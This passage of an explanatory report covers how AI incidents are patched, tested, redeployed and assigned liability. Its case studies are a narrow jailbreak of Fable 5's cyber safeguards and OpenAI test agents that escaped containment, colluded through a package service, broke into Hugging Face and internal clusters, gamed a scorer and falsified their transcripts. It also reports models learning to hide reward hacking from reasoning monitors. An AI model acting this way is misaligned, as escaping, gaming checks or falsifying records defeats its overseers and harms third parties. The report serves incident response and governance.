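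**Illustration 2.** A patch reduces the success rate of the shop researcher's trick from 2% to 0.1% per attempt, and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one leak before the patch | Chance after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

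So the patch protects the shop well against a curious customer but poorly against an automated script. A rate limit partly helps. At three order lookups an hour, one account needs about two weeks to make 1,000 attempts, but an attacker with a hundred accounts needs only about three and a half hours. Real attempts are also not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal and changes the wording, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed.

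### Testing a patch

The figure of 0.1% is only useful if somebody has measured it. A reasonable test of a patch has five steps:

1. **Reproduce the flaw.** Engineers run the attack on a saved copy of the faulty system, with the same settings, and record how often it works. Without that rate they can't distinguish a good patch from a lucky run.
2. **Repeat the attack on the patched system.** To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 attempts without a single success.
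3. **Try variants.** They reword the request, translate it, split it over several messages or hide it in a document that the agent reads. The people who write the patch should not see all the variants, or they may unintentionally tailor it to the test.
4. **Check for lost abilities.** The shop's customers must still be able to ask for their own address.
5. **Look for new faults.** The team repeats the ordinary safety tests, along with tests for every flaw it has patched before.

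The fourth step can require more data than the second. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests before the patch and 1.3% after it. The shop would need about 20,000 chats on each version, a full day of traffic for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Companies shouldn't wait two days to close a serious leak, and few will. They can release the patch and keep measuring, as long as they are ready to withdraw it.

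ETSI and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* both recommend that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. Neither document defines "major", and the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that no launch is really "small".

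That update had also done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

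A trial that measures whether users like the answers will not catch a model that is too eager to please. The same applies to trials of patches, since a shop's customers would probably give good ratings to an agent that approves every refund. OpenAI has added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when other metrics look good. The commitment seems more useful than the tests, because the next fault will probably be one that nobody has written a test for.

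### When a patch hides the flaw

Further training can also remove the evidence of a flaw without fixing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning for misbehaviour, usually with the help of other models. If a model gets a lower reward when its reasoning mentions cheating, it can learn to stop cheating, or it can learn to keep cheating and leave it out of its reasoning.

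Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any model it released. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying a test without solving the problem, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

- terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
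- signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

A team that looked only at the reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement while the problem was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports the view that the penalty had caused it to mention them less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

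It is less clear how much exposure causes this kind of damage. OpenAI discovered that some of the models it uses to grade answers in training had also been able to read the reasoning. It found no substantial effect on how well monitors could follow the trained models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but describes an effect the evidence can't exclude. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training examples for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those examples, and got a worse score each time, it could have learned to stop mentioning such goals without any change in OpenAI's overall measure.

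The two findings are compatible. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, whereas OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning, but it mostly seems not to have affected their scores. Even so, avoiding direct penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a common training term that keeps them close to their original behaviour still learned to cheat, while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

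Anyone who tests a patch should therefore measure what the system does. If the shop's developer trains the agent to stop leaking addresses, the tester should count the addresses in its answers and the records it fetched, and ignore the agent's own account of whether it checked the customer's identity.

### Getting the patch to every copy

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can change it for all customers at once, as Microsoft did for Copilot after EchoLeak. The shop would get such a patch without doing anything, and might not know about it.

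Many developers also let a customer keep its product on a specific, dated version of the model, so that the product doesn't behave differently from one day to the next. ETSI recommends this, along with early access to new versions, so that deployers can evaluate a change before it affects them. But further training produces a new version, and a customer who stays on the old one doesn't get the repair. If twelve of the AI company's thirty shops stay on the old version, the trick still works on their websites after the company announces a fix. A classifier that screens the traffic to every version protects all thirty, which is another reason to add it first.

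The developer can end the problem by retiring the old version. Doing so overnight may break products that depended on the old behaviour, but six months' notice leaves the flaw open for that long. For a serious flaw, a deadline of a few weeks with a temporary filter on the old version seems a fair compromise. Organisations that have trained their own variant of the model need longer, since they have to repeat that training on the patched version and test the result.

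The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it. An attacker will keep the old copy. A well-meaning deployer may never hear of the new one, particularly if it uses a third party's variant of the original. ETSI requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, for each model component they give to others. The hash is meant to show that a file is authentic, but a deployer can also use it to check which version it is running.

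ETSI requires developers to provide patches only "where possible". A developer that can't provide one must have a contingency plan and must tell deployers about threats it can't resolve. For an open-weight model, the most useful plan is probably a public warning that lists the affected versions and recommends filters or narrower permissions.

A model's version number doesn't fully identify the system customers use, because the same model can behave quite differently after somebody edits its system prompt, adjusts a filter or gives it a new tool. ETSI therefore recommends keeping a log of changes to system prompts and other settings. If the shop's agent starts leaking information, the log may show that somebody rewrote its instructions the night before.

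### Whether to tell deployers about an update

Developers have some good reasons to patch silently. An announcement can point attackers to a flaw that still exists in older versions and in other companies' models. A company may also adjust its filters many times a month, and deployers who get a notice each time will stop reading the notices.

But leaving a patch unannounced probably hurts deployers more than attackers. An attacker notices a patch as soon as the trick stops working. The shop doesn't run the attack, so it learns of the change only when something else breaks, perhaps because the agent starts refusing legitimate questions about delivery addresses. Its staff may then spend days looking for the fault in their own software. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance, and its release notes gave too little information about the changes. It later called this a mistake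 and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

ETSI based its standard on a British code, which was published in January 2025 with the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). Both documents require the developer to notify deployers (which they call "system operators") of security updates, but neither requires advance notice. The deployer, however, must tell its users before it updates a model. A shop whose supplier changes the model without warning can't meet that duty. The developer's duty also covers only security, so it might not extend to an update that makes a model sycophantic. Both documents are voluntary, and deployers would do better to require advance notice in their contracts.

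The notice doesn't have to reveal the flaw. For an urgent patch, the developer could tell deployers on the same day which versions have changed, what kinds of request the change may affect and how to report problems. It could then publish the details once most customers have the patch. The developer has little reason not to offer a preview of an update that isn't urgent. This takes the developer some work, but much less than it would take thirty shops to investigate the same unexplained change.

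### When a stopped system may return

After a patch works, there is still the question of who decides that the system may run again, and on what evidence. Perez found that none of the forty legal and technical instruments he examined fully sets out when operation may resume. Anthropic restored Fable 5 in stages after training a classifier that blocked the reported bypass, but no AI law had set those conditions in advance.

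Aviation has a much more developed procedure. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software, acting on data from one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first issued what was in effect a patch by instruction, ordering a change to the flight manual that told pilots how to recognise and handle the problem. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

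The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months, and issued a directive with conditions for returning the aircraft to service. New software had to compare readings from two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly or overpower the pilots. Airlines had to install it, change some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots needed new training, including simulator training. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing certify new MAX aircraft on its behalf and inspected each one itself. Other regulators made their own decisions. Europe's regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until 2023.

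Two of the regulator's practices carry over to AI. It didn't rely on the manufacturer's word, and it treated the people who operate the aircraft as part of the repair. But investigators could trace the MAX's fault to particular design decisions, which developers often can't do for a model. Twenty months is also longer than many models stay in use, so a company facing such a delay might well abandon the model and release another, perhaps with the same flaw.

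Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars in the United States shows how a product can be repaired while it stays in use. The road-safety regulator NHTSA had found that the Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla updated the cars' software remotely, adding more prominent warnings and extra checks, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. But in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because updated cars were still crashing. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla could show that it had delivered the update quickly, but it is much harder to show that drivers had become more attentive.

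The shop can set simpler conditions. Before the agent returns, the shop should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Does the suspected cause explain what the logs show, or has the shop removed the permission that made the harm possible?
- Has somebody who didn't write the patch tested it?
- Have staff dealt with every task that the agent left unfinished?
- Is there a monitor for this particular flaw, and a level at which staff will stop the agent again?
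- Do the people on shift know what has changed?

The agent can then return in stages, first to a small share of chats and later to all of them. This exposes common faults quickly, but rare ones can take weeks to appear. Suppose the agent also confuses two customers with the same name in one chat out of 2,000. The shop would need about 6,000 chats without a mix-up to be 95% confident that it has reduced that rate. If it sends 5% of its 20,000 daily chats to the repaired agent, this takes six days, and at 1% it takes a month. The calculation assumes that staff notice every mix-up. After a deliberate attack, a week without incidents is even weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the attackers may not have tried again.

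### When a regulator has to approve the change

A patch to the shop's agent doesn't need anyone's approval. For some systems, such as medical software, an unreviewed change could be illegal, so a developer who knows how to repair a fault may still have to wait for approval.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many significant changes to medical devices before the changed device goes on sale. Since 2022 the law has let manufacturers avoid repeated reviews by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device application. The FDA authorises the plan and the device together. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new application if each one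 passes the agreed tests and the device keeps its intended use.

For example, software that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays might miss them in images from a new scanner. If the plan provides for retraining on new scanners and sets a minimum accuracy, the manufacturer can retrain, test and release the model. If the repair requires an extra input that isn't in the plan, such as the patient's medical history, the manufacturer may need a new review. Because incidents often involve kinds of fault that nobody foresaw, the plan works well for only some of them.

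The FDA also lets manufacturers make some urgent repairs without a new application. For devices sold under 510(k) clearance, the agency's most common route to market, this generally covers changes made only to strengthen cybersecurity or to return the device to its cleared specification. A model has no precise specification for most of its behaviour, so it can be hard to say whether retraining restores the device or changes it.

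The EU AI Act similarly requires the developer of a high-risk system to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the developer determined in advance and documented don't count. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal duties, so a hospital should be careful about retraining a diagnostic tool itself, even to correct an obvious fault.

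A narrow patch, such as a filter that blocks one kind of output, will often not count as a substantial modification, though it could if it makes the system less accurate for some patients. The Cyber Resilience Act is clearer about ordinary security patches. Under its preamble, an update that reduces cybersecurity risk without changing the product's intended purpose is not a substantial modification. A comparable statement for safety patches under the AI Act would help developers that have to act within hours.

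The AI Act could also discourage thorough repairs to older high-risk systems, which lose their exemption if their design changes significantly. A developer with a faulty exempt system might therefore keep adding filters instead of redesigning it.

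## Two incidents of 2026 from discovery to repair

In June 2026 Anthropic needed the US government's consent to return a repaired model to service, although no AI law required it. In July OpenAI's agents left an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI decided for itself when its tests could resume. The companies have since published detailed accounts of both incidents.

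### A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block risky requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the release. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

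According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations before the release. They spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, but Anthropic's statements don't explain how, or whether Amazon had told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure would require. Amazon was well placed to do so, since it is a Glasswing partner and sells access to Anthropic's models. But the government's order came only three days after the release, and the repair took about two weeks, so an earlier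 private report might not have prevented the withdrawal.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The letter contained no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Perez notes that the government has neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis.

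Since Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The order came at 11:21 p.m. on a Friday for a German shop with an agent running on Fable 5. Anthropic's other models kept running, so a shop with a tested fallback could have switched to one of them.

### The dispute over the withdrawal

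The government has not set out its case in public. As far as outsiders can tell, it acted because someone had demonstrated how to bypass the safeguards of a model with Mythos 5's abilities.

Anthropic complied but objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. The bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, work that defenders do every day. The vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, it wrote, that standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

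The availability of other models is the most persuasive of these points, because withdrawing a model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

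However, these tests measured what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and on 12 June the government could not easily rule out that a skilled attacker might take their technique further. In its first statement, Anthropic also mentioned only that the technique had identified vulnerabilities, and it mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June. The government therefore had some reason to want a short pause while experts examined the technique, but much less reason to impose an open-ended withdrawal without explaining what Anthropic had to prove.

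The order was also a poor fit for the danger. Export controls restrict what foreigners can obtain, but an American attacker could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Anthropic could have contained the bypass and left most users unaffected by temporarily sending every cybersecurity request to a weaker model. That would still have breached the directive, because foreign nationals could have used Fable 5 for other things.

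### What allowed the models to return

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

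The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". The tests gave the government evidence from its own experts, which is better than a developer's assurance. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the results, so outsiders can't tell how much the new classifier improved on the old safeguards. The 99% figure covers one known technique and gives little indication of how the classifier handles variations on it.

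The models returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls on Fable 5.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide through its own products, with access through the large cloud companies to follow as quickly as possible.

The version with fewer safeguards thus came back first. This makes sense because the government could check a short list of organisations, whereas the safety of Fable 5 depends on blocking dangerous requests from people nobody has checked. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

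Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to future models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, notifying it of significant jailbreaks and letting it test the new safeguards. A new team will monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. If another company's researchers find a bypass, Anthropic and the government are now more likely to hear of it at about the same time.

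The two sides had also lacked a common way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion and probably on the second. It might score high on the third because the request was simple. A scale like this would make such a disagreement easier to see, but Anthropic's proposal doesn't specify a score at which a developer should withdraw a model, or who should decide.

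### Hugging Face stops an intruder it can't identify

The second incident began during ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to see the models' full ability, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that had escaped this environment compromised parts of Hugging Face's platform, without being instructed to, while looking for ways to pass the test.

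Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and reported the case to law enforcement. It disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. At that point, the company knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not who was running the system or which model it used.

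Hugging Face could act without this knowledge because it controlled the servers and credentials under attack. It could not stop the agents themselves, which continued to run at OpenAI for almost another week and turned to OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face's defences may not be the only reason the attack subsided, because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and outside investigators could not establish why.

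The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weak.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked many of the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Fable 5 had returned with a stricter classifier less than two weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether that classifier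 caused any of the refusals, but the refusals show that safeguards against attackers can also hinder victims.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen credentials and attack data from leaving the company.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. The table follows OpenAI's 26 August technical report, and times are in UTC.

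| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software-package service, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incidents did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the same service to communicate and to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
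| 5 July | The service had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running at all |

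The decision of 27 June looks like the worst mistake, because the responders had already linked the activity to a particular test and could have stopped it with little disruption. OpenAI could pause a model for this kind of behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that on 20 July the company described a separate case in which it had paused an unreleased model that left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The on-call staff in June seem to have lacked a rule for when to do so.

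The repair on 5 and 6 July addressed the software but did not change the agents' behaviour. Responders closed the route they had found and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the package service. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the agents' messages. But nobody had explained why agents in a test were attacking the service, and the people in charge didn't understand that the agents were working together. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight agents reached the internet again.

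On 19 July, the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

### How the companies traced the attack and whom they told

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert two days later did not at first seem related. On 20 July OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials they had found, and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the outside account where the agents stored their files and the name of an OpenAI server.

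The companies identified the source by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had a clue in its own data, but it isn't clear when its investigators recognised the server's name. An established contact point between AI developers and the platforms their agents might attack could have saved some days.

OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection that same day and told the public on 21 July. It also reported further flaws to JFrog in an ordinary coordinated disclosure, and JFrog has fixed them. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities, according to Willison (2026).

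Other affected parties probably waited longer to be notified. Starting on 9 July, the agents had used an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without access controls. Modal's part in the incident became public on 28 July, when Reuters reported it. The same day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four services besides Hugging Face and that it was still notifying the services' owners. OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office.

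### How the accounts changed

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later the company described the second model as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. The August report identified this prototype as the main cause. Hugging Face also corrected its account, which at first gave the impression that the agents had compromised Modal itself rather than one of Modal's customers.

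OpenAI's account of its own detection changed most in substance. In July the company wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true, but readers could not know that the discovery came six days after the intrusion ended, or that OpenAI had missed signs of trouble since May. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report, that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

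OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had worked out the required answers within hours, but believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

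Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, so hiding the answers better would not be a complete repair. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. The company is now training models to recognise a broken or impossible task and then stop or ask for clarification.

METR's investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Their findings have important limits:

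- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they say so.
- They relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to read the transcripts.
- They did not examine the missed warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs.
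- They worried that harsh treatment would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting decisions.

The explanation of why OpenAI's staff failed to act therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI had brought it in as an adviser.

The transcripts are not fully reliable either. The agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts examined they succeeded, though only in places and on a small scale. This gives investigators a strong reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them and to compare each agent's transcript with records from other systems.

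### Whether reporting laws applied

The intrusion happened during an internal test, so laws that apply to models on the market did not clearly cover it. TNW identified this gap in Article 55 of the EU AI Act for the unreleased prototype. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. Agents running on a version of that model with fewer safeguards took part in the attack.

California's SB 53 does not depend on release in the same way, but three of its four incident categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it.

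Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the intrusion might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met all of them. ExploitGym tests hacking ability and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. But nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's evidence of falsified transcripts has since made deception easier to argue. The increased risk of catastrophe is still the hardest condition to meet, because the intrusion injured nobody and its link to any future disaster is indirect.

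In practice, the law did not lead to a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's reporting that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, and adds that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The company has since asked the state to tighten the law. Arnold and Llerena recommend that reporting duties cover unreleased models and unexpected failures that have not yet caused harm.

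### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first extended the shutdown from the test to the models. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the prototype's model family was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running with little traffic. This suggests that a developer can overlook a copy even when it has full control of its servers.

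The company then restricted internet access across its research systems and moved risky code into better-isolated environments. It now requires monitors on the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. OpenAI already had such monitors but was not running them on the tests involved in the incident. According to OpenAI, the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

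This estimate is plausible but optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done, and the next incident may look different. An alert also does little good if nobody acts on it, as the events of 27 June showed.

The more important change may therefore be the rule for responding to alerts. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff have the authority to end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity, even without proof of danger.

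If this rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, five hours before they began to stop them. But it might not have applied, because it concerns alerts about models' reasoning and actions, and this alert came from an ordinary security tool. Somebody would also have had to class the alert as severe. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds, and on tools that can halt every test of a given kind at once.

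A new protocol will also specify which teams must respond, who may pause or isolate a system, who coordinates notices to affected parties and who approves a restart. Parts of this were still being planned in August. The stopping rule also depends on monitors that agents can't disable, as the two cases OpenAI described in October suggest.

When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. But a test with all safeguards in place doesn't measure what a model could do without them, for example if it were stolen. Developers will probably keep testing their most capable models with reduced safeguards, so these tests need stronger isolation than the products do.

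Work resumed much more slowly than after the outage of 5 July. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while the company ran smaller experiments, and only some other research had restarted. OpenAI decides separately whether to restart each type of work, based on the network restrictions, monitoring and review that apply to it. The company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the repairs, but no outside authority had to approve the restart.

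| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | Amazon researchers | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Who stopped it | Anthropic, after a Commerce Department order | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI in its tests, from 19 July |
| Who made the repair | Anthropic, working with the government and Amazon | Hugging Face on its platform; OpenAI in its research systems; JFrog in its software |
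| Who was notified | The government knew of the bypass before its order of 12 June; Anthropic told customers and the public that day | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public by 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, and also informed JFrog, the EU's AI Office and the owners of other affected services |
| Who decided that work could resume | The US government, on 26 June for some users of Mythos 5 and on 30 June for Fable 5 | OpenAI, with review by its own safety bodies |

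## Who answers when disclosure, stopping or patching fails

When a company ignores a report, stops a system too late or issues a bad patch, the loss often falls on someone who could not have prevented it. Perez notes that US law has not settled who is responsible when a stop fails, comes too late or should not have happened. Older rules on products, contracts and negligence cover some of these cases. In the EU, a new product-liability law that expressly covers software applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

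### Five duties and who holds them

Responsibility for an incident has five parts: knowing that something is wrong, telling the people who need to hear it, stopping the harm, repairing the system and compensating the people harmed. Some entries in the table are legal duties, while others are only contract terms or good practice.

| Duty | Developer | Deployer | Operator | Infrastructure provider | Regulator | Where control and legal duty diverge |
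|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To know | Monitor the model and read reports | Monitor its own product | Read alerts | Monitor its own systems | Review what companies report | The developer can compare traffic from all its customers, but few laws make it look for ordinary harm |
| To tell | Report serious incidents to authorities | Report data breaches to the authority and, if the risk is high, to the people affected | Tell a supervisor | Tell customers about breaches of its own systems | Warn other authorities and sometimes the public | The developer knows which customers share a flaw, but seldom has to warn them of an ordinary leak |
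| To stop | Restrict the model if an authority orders it | Suspend a high-risk system that may be dangerous, from December 2027 in the EU | Use the stop control, if the employer allows it | Cut off service where a contract or court order requires it | Order a stop where it has the power | Cloud companies can act within minutes, but the stop laws in Perez's survey don't cover their servers |
| To repair | Patch the model | Adopt the patch or reduce permissions | Watch the repaired system | Patch its own systems | Demand a correction | A deployer may answer to customers for a flaw that only the developer can remove |
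| To compensate | Pay for harm from defects or carelessness | The same, and for breaches of its contracts and of data-protection law | Rarely pays, because the employer normally does | Pays mostly what its contracts provide | Rarely pays | Contracts can leave most of a loss with a company that had no control over the flaw |

The duty to compensate supports the other four duties. A developer that has to pay for leaks has a reason to look for them, warn customers and issue patches, even where no law explicitly requires those steps. The strength of this incentive depends on which losses the law covers and how hard they are to prove.

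### Defective software under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Member states must have national laws implementing it in force by 9 December 2026. Products on the market before that date stay under the old law. A later update that substantially modifies such a product probably brings it under the new one, because the modified version counts as a new product.

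It used to be unclear whether software was a "product". The preamble to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), makes clear that AI systems are products, whether they run on a customer's device or on the developer's servers. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

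The biggest change for AI developers concerns what happens after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. For software, that defence is much weaker. The product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through another firm. During that time the manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from:

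- its software, including an update
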